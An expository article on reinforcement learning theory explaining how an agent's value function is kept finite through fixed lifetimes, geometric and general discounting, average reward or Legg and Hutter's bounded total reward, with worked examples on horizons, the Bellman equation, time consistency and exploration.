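# Discounting future reward or bounding total reward by one: how an agent's value function is kept finite

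## What does an agent maximise, and why can adding up its rewards fail?

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn from reward, a number they receive after each action that indicates how well things are going. The agent may be a chess program, a robot that fetches coffee, or a mathematical function too large for any computer to run. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can. Its value function measures how much reward it can expect from a given way of behaving.

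An agent that runs for a hundred steps maximises the expected sum of its hundred rewards. If the run never ends, that sum is often infinite. The usual solution is to multiply each reward by a weight that shrinks with delay. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which defines machine intelligence mathematically, instead leaves rewards unweighted and considers only environments where they never add up to more than one.

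### Actions, observations and rewards

An agent and its environment take turns. At step k the agent chooses an action a_k, and the environment returns an observation o_k and a reward r_k. The rewards r_1, r_2, … lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

Legg and Hutter use a separate reward signal to tell an agent what its goal is. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would require a command of language that even a dog lacks. Reward works like treats in animal training. The agent always seeks more reward, so its goal is fixed in a narrow sense, but in a broader sense the goal can be whatever the environment rewards.

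The record of everything that has happened up to step k is the history, h_k = a_1 o_1 r_1 … a_k o_k r_k. (Legg and Hutter let the environment send the first signal, whereas Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, let the agent act first. Nothing of substance hangs on the order.) A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or probabilities over actions, for each history so far. An environment μ gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given the history and the action the agent has just taken. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities step by step yields the probability of a whole history of m steps:

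P(h_m) = π(a_1) · μ(o_1 r_1 | a_1) · π(a_2 | h_1) · μ(o_2 r_2 | h_1 a_2) · … · π(a_m | h_{m−1}) · μ(o_m r_m | h_{m−1} a_m)

The policy's value over those m steps is the average of r_1 + … + r_m across all possible histories, weighted by their probabilities.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the set-up with a Two Coins Game. In each round, the player guesses whether two tossed 50-cent coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads. A correct guess wins both coins, a reward of 1, and a wrong guess wins nothing. With fair coins, the probability of no heads is 1/4, of one head 1/2 and of two heads 1/4. The expected reward per round is therefore 1/2 for the policy "always guess 1", 1/4 for "always guess 0" and 1/3 for guessing at random. Over ten rounds, the values of these policies are 5, 2.5 and about 3.3. Under "always guess 1", a two-round history with one head in the first round and two in the second has probability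 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 and a total reward of 1.

If the coins are biased so that each lands heads with probability p, a guess of 2 is right with probability p² and a guess of 1 with probability 2p(1−p), so 2 becomes the better guess once p exceeds 2/3.

Now suppose that the player does not know the bias. Before the first round, somebody secretly picks a pair of coins at random, either a fair pair or a pair with p = 0.9. The best opening guess is 2, which is right with probability 0.53, against 0.34 for a guess of 1. If two heads came up, the biased pair is now more likely and the player should guess 2 again. If one head came up, a guess of 1 is slightly better, with a 0.415 probability of being right against 0.398 for a guess of 2. If no heads came up, a guess of 1 is clearly better. Over two rounds this policy has a value of about 1.09, compared with 1.06 for "always guess 2" and 0.68 for "always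 guess 1", because it lets the action depend on the history.

### Markov decision processes

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes a simpler kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) explain in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that if an agent can observe the state of an MDP and its rewards add up, it can do as well by choosing each action from the current state and step number alone as it could by using its full history.

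The fair-coin game is an MDP with a single state, since all rounds are alike. The game with the secret pair is not an MDP if "state" means the latest toss. When the last round gave a single head, the probability that a given pair is in play still depends on whether the earlier rounds were a long run of double heads or a mixed record. The game becomes an MDP if the state is the number of rounds and the number of heads so far, because these two counts contain all the available information about which pair is in play.

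Boutilier and colleagues conclude that the Markov property belongs to a model, not to the system it describes. In one of their examples, an office robot should never leave mail lying for more than ten minutes. If the state records only where the robot is and whether there is mail, it doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the robot has broken that rule. Including the waiting time solves this but greatly increases the number of states.

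Taken to the limit, the trick turns any environment into an MDP by counting each complete history as a separate state. But histories only get longer, so the agent never visits the same state twice and cannot learn about a state by returning to it. Work on very general agents therefore usually defines the value of a policy *after a given history*. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) points out that this definition includes MDPs and partially observable MDPs as special cases. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, do not assume the Markov property because they study agents meant to succeed across a vast array of environments.

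In both settings, adding up the rewards is a disputed modelling choice. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. Wyeth and Hutter generalise this by letting an agent maximise the expected value of other functions of its history. The sum is still the standard choice, and its best-known difficulty arises when there are infinitely many steps.

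### Two policies that both total infinity

If one policy earns 0.1 at every step and another earns 0.9, they have collected 1 and 9 after 10 steps, and 100 and 900 after 1,000. The second is clearly better, since its lead grows by 0.8 every step. Yet both totals over all steps are infinite, and infinity minus infinity is undefined, so comparing the totals can't show which policy is better. Likewise, in the coin game, always guessing 1 and always guessing 0 both have infinite value, although one earns twice as much as the other.

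Many other policies tie with these pairs. They include every policy whose expected reward stays above some fixed positive amount, however small, and every policy that wastes its first million steps and then does reasonably well. Some policies whose rewards shrink towards zero also tie, because the total stays finite only if the rewards shrink fast enough. If the reward at step k is 1/k, the running total first passes 10 at step 12,367 and grows very slowly after that, but it grows without limit. Rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to exactly 1.

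If no reward is negative, the infinite sum exists, either as a finite number or as infinity, but with negative rewards it may not exist. For example, rewards of 1, −1, 1, −1, … give running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which never settle on a value.

Rescaling rewards can make a finite sum infinite and so erase a correct ranking. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, notes that rewards in any range from a to b can be converted to the range from 0 to 1 by subtracting a and dividing by b − a. His results for average and discounted value still hold after this change, but a plain infinite sum may stop working. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, and 0 afterwards. A ten-step route totals −10 and a twenty-step route −20, so the sum ranks them correctly. Adding 1 to every reward brings them into the range from 0 to 1, and the robot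 then receives 0 until it arrives and 1 at every step thereafter. Both routes now total infinity, so the sum no longer ranks the shorter one higher, even though the better reward at each step is still the better one.

This matters even for real machines, which do stop, because their designers often don't know in advance when that will be. Hutter remarks that how long people are willing to let a system run often depends on how well it performs.

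### Four remedies, each with two jobs

The literature offers four ways out:

- **A fixed lifetime:** choose a number of steps m in advance and maximise the expected value of r_1 + … + r_m.
- **Discount weights:** multiply the reward of each step k by a weight γ_k, choose the weights so that they have a finite sum, and maximise the expected value of γ_1 r_1 + γ_2 r_2 + ….
- **The average per step:** maximise the limit that (r_1 + … + r_m)/m approaches as m grows, where there is one.
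- **A bound on the total:** admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, and maximise the plain sum.

Boutilier and colleagues describe all four, but they treat a bounded total reward as a feature of some problems, such as the robot's trip to a goal. Legg and Hutter require it of every environment in which they measure an agent.

The second remedy works because no reward exceeds 1, so the weighted sum cannot exceed the sum of the weights. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) therefore requires the weights to have a finite sum, since otherwise the value might not exist. Weights of 1/k do not meet this requirement because, like the rewards of 1/k, they add up to infinity.

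Three of the remedies directly rank the policies that earn 0.1 and 0.9 per step. A lifetime of 100 steps gives them values of 10 and 90. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … give 0.1 and 0.9, as does the average. The fourth remedy, which bounds total reward by 1, excludes this example because even 0.1 per step exceeds the bound at the eleventh step. The environment's designer must first shrink the rewards, for instance by dividing the reward at step k by 2^k, which makes the plain sums 0.1 and 0.9 as well.

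That pair is an easy case, since one policy is better at every step. Legg and Hutter give a harder one. Their first agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. The second spends 80 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first has about 90 and the second 36. They are tied at cycle 640, with 576 each, and after 1,000 cycles the second leads by 936 to 900. All of these totals are finite, but which agent is better still depends on how much weight early reward gets relative to late reward.

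A remedy must therefore keep the sum finite and, separately, set how much early reward counts relative to later reward. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes discounting as doing both. Legg and Hutter separate the two to argue that an agent's value does not require discounting.

Remedies that do the first job equally well can disagree completely about the second. A standard survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning*, offers a choice of three actions. The first leads after a delay of two steps to a steady reward of 2 per step, the second after five steps to 10, and the third after six steps to 11. (Dividing everything by 11 would bring the rewards into the usual range without changing any ranking.)

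| What the agent maximises | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over 5 steps | **6** | 0 | 0 |
| Sum with weights 1, 0.9, 0.81, … | 16.2 | **59.0** | 58.5 |
| Average per step | 2 | 10 | **11** |
| Total over 1,000 steps | 1,996 | 9,950 | **10,934** |

The first three criteria pick three different actions. The last row repeats the first with a longer lifetime, and the choice moves from the first action to the third. (The survey names the second action as best over 1,000 steps, but the payments favour the third.)

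Each remedy weighs early rewards against later ones differently. A fixed lifetime counts every step up to m equally and ignores every later step. Discounting assigns an explicit weight to each step. The long-run average ignores any finite opening stretch, so an agent may waste a million steps without lowering its score. Bounding the total reward leaves every weight at 1, so the sizes of the rewards available early and late in the environment determine how much an agent gains by waiting.

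## What does the discount factor do?

Discounting usually has a single parameter, the discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. Legg and Hutter calculate that with γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. This is called geometric discounting because the weights form a geometric sequence. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) traces it to a model that the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937.

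### What the weights add up to

Let S be the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …. Multiplying every term by γ gives γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is S without its first term. So S − γS = 1, which gives S = 1/(1−γ). This assumes the sum is finite, which it is because the first n terms add up to (1−γⁿ)/(1−γ) and γⁿ shrinks towards 0 as n grows. For γ = 0.95, the sum is 20.

Legg and Hutter give the first reward the weight γ instead of 1, so their weights add up to γ/(1−γ), or 19 for γ = 0.95. In general, the weights from step k onward have the sum Γ_k = γᵏ/(1−γ). Dividing by the sum of all the weights gives the normalised value of a policy:

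V = (1/Γ_1) · E[γr_1 + γ²r_2 + γ³r_3 + …]

Here E is the expected value over all possible histories. The sum in brackets is 0 if every reward is 0 and Γ_1 if every reward is 1. Rewards between 0 and 1 therefore keep the sum between 0 and Γ_1, and dividing by Γ_1 puts V between 0 and 1. A policy that earns the same reward c at every step has a normalised value of c, whatever γ is. The division doesn't change how policies rank, because Γ_1 is the same for every policy at a given γ.

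To value the rest of an agent's run, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) divides the remaining discounted rewards by the remaining discount weight, Γ_k. Without this division, an agent's value would shrink over time even if its prospects stayed the same. With γ = 0.95, an agent certain to receive a reward of 1 at every step would have an unnormalised value of 19 at the start and only 0.11 after a hundred steps.

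### The Bellman equation

Geometric weights allow a short cut in computing values. From step k onward, the next reward holds a share γᵏ/Γ_k = 1−γ of the remaining weight, and everything after it holds a share Γ_{k+1}/Γ_k = γ. The value of a situation is therefore a weighted average of the next reward and the value of the situation that follows. In an MDP, the best achievable value V(s) of a state s satisfies

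V(s) = the maximum, over actions a, of E[(1−γ)·r + γ·V(s′)]

where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Textbooks usually leave out the factor 1−γ in front of r, which makes every value 1/(1−γ) times as large and changes no choice of action. Leike's version, with histories in place of states, needs no Markov property.

The unknown V appears on both sides of the equation. One way to solve it, value iteration, starts from any guess, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess and repeats. Suppose that a robot in room A earns 0.5 for every step it stays there. It can also spend one unpaid step moving to room B, where it earns 1 per step ever after. With γ = 0.9, two opposite starting guesses develop as follows:

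| Updates | A, starting from 0 | B, starting from 0 | A, starting from 1 | B, starting from 1 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.19 | 0.905 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.171 | 0.271 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.729 |

Both runs approach the true values, 0.9 for A and 1 for B. In the run that starts from 0, staying in A looks better for the first two updates, and moving looks better from the third on. This is because each update in that run plans one step further ahead, and moving earns less reward than staying when only one or two steps remain.

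The gap shrinks by a factor of 0.9 each time because γ is 0.9. If any two guesses differ by at most d in every state, then for each action the right-hand sides differ by at most γd, because the next reward is the same under both guesses and only the term γ·V(s′) differs. If every action's value changes by at most γd, so does the highest of them. Each update therefore leaves the guesses at most γ times as far apart as before, and n updates leave them at most γⁿ times as far apart. Two different solutions cannot exist, because an update would have to leave both unchanged while bringing them closer together. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, name this property, called contraction, as one of three main reasons why discounted reward is easier to handle than average reward. The argument fails at γ = 1 because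 the gap need not shrink.

Values take longer to compute when γ is closer to 1. Reducing an initial error of 1 to below 0.01 takes at most 44 updates with γ = 0.9 and at most 4,603 with γ = 0.999. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a high γ slows the convergence of learning algorithms, while a low one can lead to a policy that does badly in the long run. Because a lower γ gives distant rewards less weight, it makes estimates from experience less noisy but also biases them.

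Another convenience of discounting is that, in an MDP with no end, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state, however many steps have passed. Boutilier and colleagues cite Ronald Howard (1960) for this result. With a fixed lifetime, the best action can depend on how many steps are left, as their example of an office robot shows. The robot's attempts to deliver mail always succeed, while each attempt to deliver coffee succeeds with a probability of only 0.3 but brings a larger reward. The robot should pick up the mail when it has two steps left, but fetch the coffee when it has three, because it then has two chances to deliver the coffee and the expected total is 2.43, against 2.0 for the mail.

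### How far ahead does the agent look?

An agent with γ = 0 takes the largest immediate reward. With any other γ, an agent choosing between 1 unit of reward now and 2 units after n steps values the delayed reward at 2γⁿ, so it prefers to wait only if γⁿ exceeds 1/2. With γ = 0.95, it will wait 13 steps for the 2 units (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.513) but not 14 (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.488). The longest wait it accepts grows slowly with the size of the delayed reward, to 44 steps for 10 units and 134 steps for 1,000.

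Hutter defines the effective horizon as the number of steps after which at most half of the remaining weight is left. Under geometric discounting, the share left after h steps is Γ_{k+h}/Γ_k = γʰ, which falls to one half at h = ln 2 / ln(1/γ). Hutter also uses the quasi-horizon, Γ_k/γ_k, which is the remaining weight divided by the weight of the next reward and equals 1/(1−γ). Neither horizon depends on the current step k, so an agent that discounts geometrically looks equally far ahead at every age.

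| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Quasi-horizon (steps) | Weight left beyond the quasi-horizon | Steps until at most 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 34.9% | 44 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 35.8% | 90 |
| 0.99 | 69.0 | 100 | 36.6% | 459 |
| 0.999 | 692.8 | 1,000 | 36.8% | 4,603 |

The literature does not use these names consistently. Legg and Hutter call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon. Hutter's paper gives the half-weight formula correctly in its table of discounts, but its introduction inverts it, as ln(1/γ). With that formula, the horizon would be about a twentieth of a step for γ = 0.95 and would shrink as γ approached 1, although the same introduction correctly describes the horizon as growing without limit. Leike lets the user choose what share of the weight may remain, as do Kim and Lee, so one half is only one possible setting.

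An agent with γ = 0.95 gives about 36% of its total weight to rewards after step 20. Legg and Hutter's statement that such an agent "will not plan further than about 20 cycles ahead" is therefore fair as a rough indication of scale, but not as a limit. For example, the agent might have to choose between a reward of 0.35 at every step and no reward for 20 steps followed by 1 at every step. It chooses the second option, which has a normalised value of 0.358 compared with 0.35 for the first, even though all of the second option's reward comes after step 20.

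A cut-off at 90 steps would be safer. Leike proves that ignoring all rewards after h steps changes a normalised value by at most γʰ, which is below 0.01 for h = 90. Keeping the error below 0.01 in the unnormalised sum, which can reach 20, takes 149 steps.

Still, every γ below 1 limits how far ahead an agent looks. Hutter observes that for any horizon, some task needs a longer one. For example, five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. The limit also affects how much an agent explores. Suppose an agent knows that one slot machine pays 0.6 on every pull. A second machine pays either 1 every time or nothing ever, and a single pull would show which. The agent gives the first possibility a 5% chance. With γ = 0.95, trying the second machine has a value of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.59, which is less than 0.6, so the agent never tries it. If that machine does pay 1, the agent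 loses 0.4 per step forever. With γ = 0.99, the value of trying is 0.61 and the agent pulls, but a small enough initial chance would deter that agent too. Hutter cites proofs that for every γ below 1, even an optimal policy can get stuck with an inferior machine.

Raising γ can also switch the agent's preference from one option to another and back again. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork at which the agent goes left when γ is very low or very high, and right when it is in between. For example, suppose the left branch gives a reward of 0.3 at once and 0.8 two steps later, while the right branch gives 1 after one step. The right branch is then better only for γ between 0.5 and 0.75. For an MDP with finitely many states and actions, Dewanto and Gallagher cite a 1966 result by Richard Smallwood that divides the range of γ into finitely many intervals, each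 with a policy that is optimal throughout it, so the number of such switches is limited.

### The patient agent and the quick one

Legg and Hutter's example of two agents shows how high γ may have to be. The patient agent earns 0.2 per cycle for 80 cycles and 1.0 per cycle after that, while the quick agent earns 0.9 per cycle throughout. Without discounting, the patient agent's total reward overtakes the quick agent's after cycle 640.

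Whether the patient agent also has the higher discounted value depends on γ. Suppose that it earns 0.2 in each of its exploratory cycles. The first 80 cycles hold a share 1−γ⁸⁰ of the weight and the rest hold γ⁸⁰, so its normalised value is

0.2 × (1−γ⁸⁰) + 1.0 × γ⁸⁰ = 0.2 + 0.8γ⁸⁰

The quick agent's value is 0.9 for every γ. The patient agent's value is 0.21 at γ = 0.95, 0.56 at γ = 0.99 and 0.94 at γ = 0.999. It exceeds the quick agent's value when γ⁸⁰ is greater than 0.875, which requires γ above about 0.9983.

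At the break-even point the effective horizon is about 415 steps, more than five times as long as the exploration itself, because exploring gives up 0.7 per cycle and later gains only 0.1 per cycle. An earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006), compares an agent that always acts at random, for an expected 0.5 per cycle, with one that earns nothing for 100 cycles, 1 per cycle until cycle 5,000 and 0.5 from then on. The second agent gives up 0.5 per cycle at first and later gains the same amount. It has the higher discounted value once γ exceeds about 0.9931, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 100 steps.

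No calculation of this kind shows which γ is right. Legg and Hutter want a single measure of intelligence, and they object that discounting leaves the weighting of early against late reward as a free parameter.

### Discounting as a risk of stopping

The discount factor γ sometimes describes a real feature of the person or environment being modeled. Economists treat it as part of a person's preferences, whereas reinforcement learning researchers often choose it as a tuning parameter, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Dewanto and Gallagher similarly distinguish environments with an inherent discount from those where the designer imposes an artificial one. An inherent discount can come from interest on money, in which case γ = 0.95 corresponds to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ, or about 5.3% per step. It can also come from the risk that the run will end.

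If the run stops with probability 1−γ after every step, whatever the agent does, the agent collects its first reward for certain, the second with probability γ, the third with probability γ², and so on. Its expected *undiscounted* total is therefore E[r_1 + γr_2 + γ²r_3 + …], which is the expected discounted sum. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, prove this equivalence and trace it to a 1970 book by Cyrus Derman.

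On this reading, the quasi-horizon is the mean length of a run, and the effective horizon, rounded up to a whole step, is the median. With γ = 0.95 the average run lasts 20 steps, half of all runs are over by step 14, and the 36% of weight beyond step 20 is the probability that a run lasts longer than average.

If there is a real risk that the process will end, that risk determines γ. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an industrial process that its controller adjusts once an hour and that has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, or about 175,000 hours. This implies a γ of about 0.999998, which is awkward for computation because the contraction argument guarantees that an error shrinks to a hundredth of its size only after about 2.3 million updates.

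Ribera Borrell and colleagues note that discounting and random stopping are equivalent only in expectation. If an agent earns 1 at every step and γ = 0.95, the discounted sum is always 20. The total with random stopping also averages 20, but one run in twenty ends with a total of 1, and the standard deviation is about 19.5. The two are therefore not interchangeable when the spread of outcomes matters.

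A constant γ also means that the modelled risk of termination does not depend on the agent's behaviour. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that the model may be inaccurate where termination depends on states or actions. Suppose a robot can reach a goal worth 1 in five steps by a staircase, where it has a 20% chance of breaking down, or in ten steps by a safe ramp. With discounting alone at γ = 0.99, the stairs are worth 0.95 and the ramp 0.90. Including the chance of a breakdown lowers the stairs to 0.76, so the ramp is better. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore multiplies γ by a survival probability that depends on the state and action. Updating still converges because the product is never larger than γ.

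Many tasks carry no such risk, or far less than a γ chosen for convenience would imply. Boutilier and colleagues find it hard to justify discounting future rewards in many realistic AI problems. Their office robot has to bring coffee whenever somebody asks, and next week's coffee matters as much as today's.

Finally, the agent must know the risk. If it is unsure how dangerous its surroundings are, each step it survives is evidence that they are fairly safe. Fedus and colleagues, building on work by the biologist Peter Sozou, show that averaging over the possible risks gives weights that do not shrink by a constant factor with each step.

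## Can an agent's horizon grow with its age?

An agent with a constant γ looks equally far ahead throughout its life. Hutter objects that for any fixed horizon, some task needs a longer one, so raising γ extends the horizon but doesn't remove the problem. He suggests that a person aged k years seldom plans more than about k years ahead, and recommends weights that make an agent's horizon grow with its age in a similar way.

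### A weight for every step of the agent's life

With general discounting, the designer assigns a weight to each step of the agent's life in advance. Any sequence of weights γ_1, γ_2, … will do if none is negative, their sum is finite and some weight always remains. From step k on, a policy has the value

V_k = (1/Γ_k) · E[γ_k r_k + γ_{k+1} r_{k+1} + γ_{k+2} r_{k+2} + …]

where Γ_k is again the sum of the weights from step k onward. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, introduced this value in 2002. Geometric weights are one special case. A fixed lifetime is nearly another: m weights of 1 followed by zeros make V_1 the average reward over m steps.

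Hutter's preferred weights are roughly 1/k². The version γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)), which the literature also calls quadratic, is easier to sum because each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k+1). In the sum from step k onward, Γ_k, the −1/(k+1) in the first term cancels the +1/(k+1) in the second, and so on, leaving Γ_k = 1/k.

The share of this weight that remains after h more steps is Γ_{k+h}/Γ_k = k/(k+h). It falls to one half at h = k, so the effective horizon equals the agent's age. The next reward holds a share γ_k/Γ_k = 1/(k+1) of the remaining weight, which gives

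V_k = E[r_k/(k+1) + (k/(k+1)) · V_{k+1}]

This has the form of the Bellman equation, but with k/(k+1) in place of γ. At step 19 the agent gives the next reward the same share of the weight as an agent with γ = 0.95 would, and at step 999 the same share as one with γ = 0.999. But it gives more weight to the distant future than either of those agents. With γ = 0.95, at most 1% of the weight is left after 90 steps, while for a quadratic agent at step 19 this takes 1,881 steps.

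Other weights make the horizon grow more slowly or more quickly. The table combines examples from Hutter and Leike:

| Weights | γ_k | Γ_k | Effective horizon at step k | At step 100 | At step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 0.95ᵏ | 20 × 0.95ᵏ | constant | 14 | 14 |
| Subgeometric | e^(−√k)/√k | about 2e^(−√k) | about 1.4√k | 14 | 44 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k+1)) | 1/k | k | 100 | 1,000 |
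| Power, exponent 1.5 | 1/k^1.5 | about 2/√k | about 3k | 300 | 3,000 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln² k) | about 1/ln k | about k² | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

With power weights, the horizon is always proportional to the agent's age, but the ratio depends heavily on the exponent. An exponent of 1.1 gives a horizon of about 1,023 times the agent's age. Leike's formula for the subgeometric horizon omits a factor of 2 in its main term, and the table includes it. Near-harmonic weights start at step 2 because ln 1 is 0.

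### Keeping to a plan

Weights that do not shrink by a constant factor can make an agent change its mind. *Time Consistent Discounting* gives an example. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. But 30 days later, when they can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow, they take the $100.

Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward d days away the weight 1/(1 + κd), reproduces this reversal. With κ = 1, the $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31, or 3.23, and the $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32, or 3.44. Thirty days later, the values are 100 and 55. The preference reverses because one more day of delay halves the weight of an immediate reward but, as Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) point out in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, reduces the weight of a reward nine days away by only one eleventh. With a constant γ, each extra day reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion, so the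 agent makes the same choice on both occasions.

A quadratic agent is also more impatient about near rewards when it is young. Offered $100 on day 1 or $110 on day 2, it values them at 100/2 = 50 and 110/6 = 18.3 and takes the $100. Offered the same amounts on days 30 and 31, it values them at 100/930 = 0.108 and 110/992 = 0.111 and waits for the $110. It does not reverse this choice when day 30 arrives, because the two days still have the weights they had on day 1. The hyperbolic agent does reverse its choice, because it measures each delay from the present.

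An agent is time consistent if it never wants to depart from its earlier plan, whatever the environment and history. Let w_k(t) be the weight that an agent at step k gives to the reward of step t. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter prove that the agent is time consistent exactly when, for every k, there is a positive number α_k such that

w_k(t) = α_k · w_1(t) for all t from k onward

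In other words, the agent's later weights must be a rescaling of its first ones.

If all the weights are rescaled by a common factor, the value of every remaining plan changes by that factor, so the best plan stays the best. The proof of the converse uses environments that offer a choice between two rewards. Suppose that at step 1 the agent gives step 5 twice the weight of step 6, but at step 5 it gives step 5 only 1.5 times the weight of step 6. The agent can receive either 0.4 at step 5 or 0.7 at step 6. At step 1 it plans to take the 0.4, since 2 × 0.4 is more than 0.7. At step 5 it prefers to wait, since 1.5 × 0.4 is less than 0.7. Whenever the ratio between two weights changes, some pair of rewards produces such a reversal, so a consistent agent can change its weights only by a common factor.

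This theorem implies the economist Robert Strotz's 1955 result that if weights depend only on delay, they must be geometric for the agent to be consistent. Let f(n) be the weight of a reward n steps away. The reward of step t is t−1 steps away at step 1 and t−2 steps away at step 2, so consistency requires f(t−2) = α · f(t−1) for every t from 2 onward. Each weight is then the previous one times 1/α, which is the discount factor γ.

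The theorem also rules out the most obvious way to lengthen a horizon, raising γ as the agent ages. A young agent that uses γ = 0.9 weights step 1,001 at 0.9 times step 1,000. If it switches to γ = 0.99 before step 1,000, that ratio becomes 0.99 and its plans may change. Quadratic weights avoid this problem by fixing all the ratios at the start.

Hyperbolic weights can be consistent too, if they come from uncertainty about the risk of stopping, as in Fedus and colleagues' account. Suppose the agent's chance of surviving t steps is 1/(1 + κt). Once it has survived k steps, it should give a later step t the weight (1 + κk)/(1 + κt). This multiplies the original weight of every later step by the same factor, 1 + κk, so an agent that learns from its survival in this way keeps to its plans. It reverses them only if at every step it returns to its original beliefs about the risk.

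### An agent that postpones its reward for ever

An agent with time-inconsistent preferences can miss out on all its reward. *Time Consistent Discounting* describes an environment in which the agent may go up once to collect a reward, or go right and leave the reward for later. The reward for going up is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on.

An agent that looks two steps ahead gives the current and next rewards a weight of 1 and all later rewards a weight of 0. At step 1 it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and goes right, intending to go up and collect the 2/3 at step 2. But at step 2 the reward of 3/4 at step 3, which previously had a weight of 0, has a weight of 1, so the agent goes right again. It repeats this at every step and never collects a reward.

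An agent with consistent weights does collect the reward. For γ = 0.95, the discounted reward is highest at step 4, so the agent goes up then and gets 4/5. Waiting one more step would raise the reward by about 4% but lower its weight by 5%. A quadratic agent goes up at once and gets only 1/2, because its weights fall so steeply at first that any wait would lower the discounted reward.

Programs that play chess and similar games often search a fixed number of moves ahead, so they are inconsistent in the same way. Lattimore and Hutter note that this rarely does serious harm in practice, presumably because few games reward postponement so persistently. They also prove that an agent's loss, measured by its first weights, is at most the sum of all its later changes to those weights, plus an arbitrarily small amount. Small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in geometric weights, therefore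 do little damage.

If an agent knows that its weights will change, it can plan around its future selves as if they were other players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter prove that some policy always exists that no player wants to depart from alone. The example has two such policies, one that goes up only at odd steps and one that goes up only at even steps. Under the first, the player at step 1 takes the 1/2, because it knows that the player at step 2 would go right and it sees no other reward within two steps. Under the second, the player at step 1 goes right and the player at step 2 collects 2/3. The theory does not determine which policy the players will adopt, and Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to choose consistent weights.

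### What a growing horizon buys

With a constant γ, an agent may never try the best machine. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) traces this result, known as incomplete learning, to work by Rothschild in 1974 and extensions by Banks and Sundaram and by Brezzi and Lai. It notes that the result holds only with discounting. Kelly proved in 1981 that the corresponding rule for undiscounted rewards finds the best machine.

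The earlier example of two slot machines shows how a growing horizon helps. With γ = 0.95, the agent kept to the machine that pays a certain 0.6 and never tried the one with a 5% chance of always paying 1. If its weights are quadratic, a trial at step k has the value

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (k/(k+1)) × 0.6

which exceeds 0.6 from step 28 on. The agent does best to wait even longer, until step 55, because the pull it risks carries less and less weight relative to the future. If the chance is only 0.1%, it waits until about step 3,000. However small the chance, it eventually tries the machine, and it does so at the step that it planned from the beginning.

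Hutter proves a much more general version for agents that do not know which environment they are in. Such an agent assigns a probability to each candidate environment, updates these probabilities as it gains experience, and maximises its expected value. The theorem requires each candidate to be an MDP in which some policy visits every state infinitely often, which rules out traps. Bandits, which have a single state, are the simplest case. If γ_{k+1}/γ_k approaches 1, the gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero with probability 1, whichever candidate is the true environment.

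For quadratic weights this ratio is k/(k+2), which approaches 1. For geometric weights it stays at γ. The condition matters because it determines how much value an agent can lose during a fixed period of exploration. A quadratic agent that explores for 100 steps starting at step k risks at most 100/(k+100) of its remaining value, which is half at step 100 and 1% at step 9,900. For a geometric agent with γ = 0.95, the share at risk is 99.4% at any age.

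### What it costs

An agent whose horizon grows with its age is extremely short-sighted at the start. At step 1, quadratic weights put half of all weight on the first reward, 90% on the first nine and 99% on the first 99. Legg and Hutter's patient agent has a value of only 0.21 from step 1, compared with 0.9 for the quick agent. The patient course is better only if the agent faces the choice after step 560.

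A designer can reduce this effect by starting the step count at 1,000, which cuts the first reward's share to 1/1,001. But the starting age is then a free parameter, like γ. Legg and Hutter chose a remedy they considered simpler than quadratic weights.

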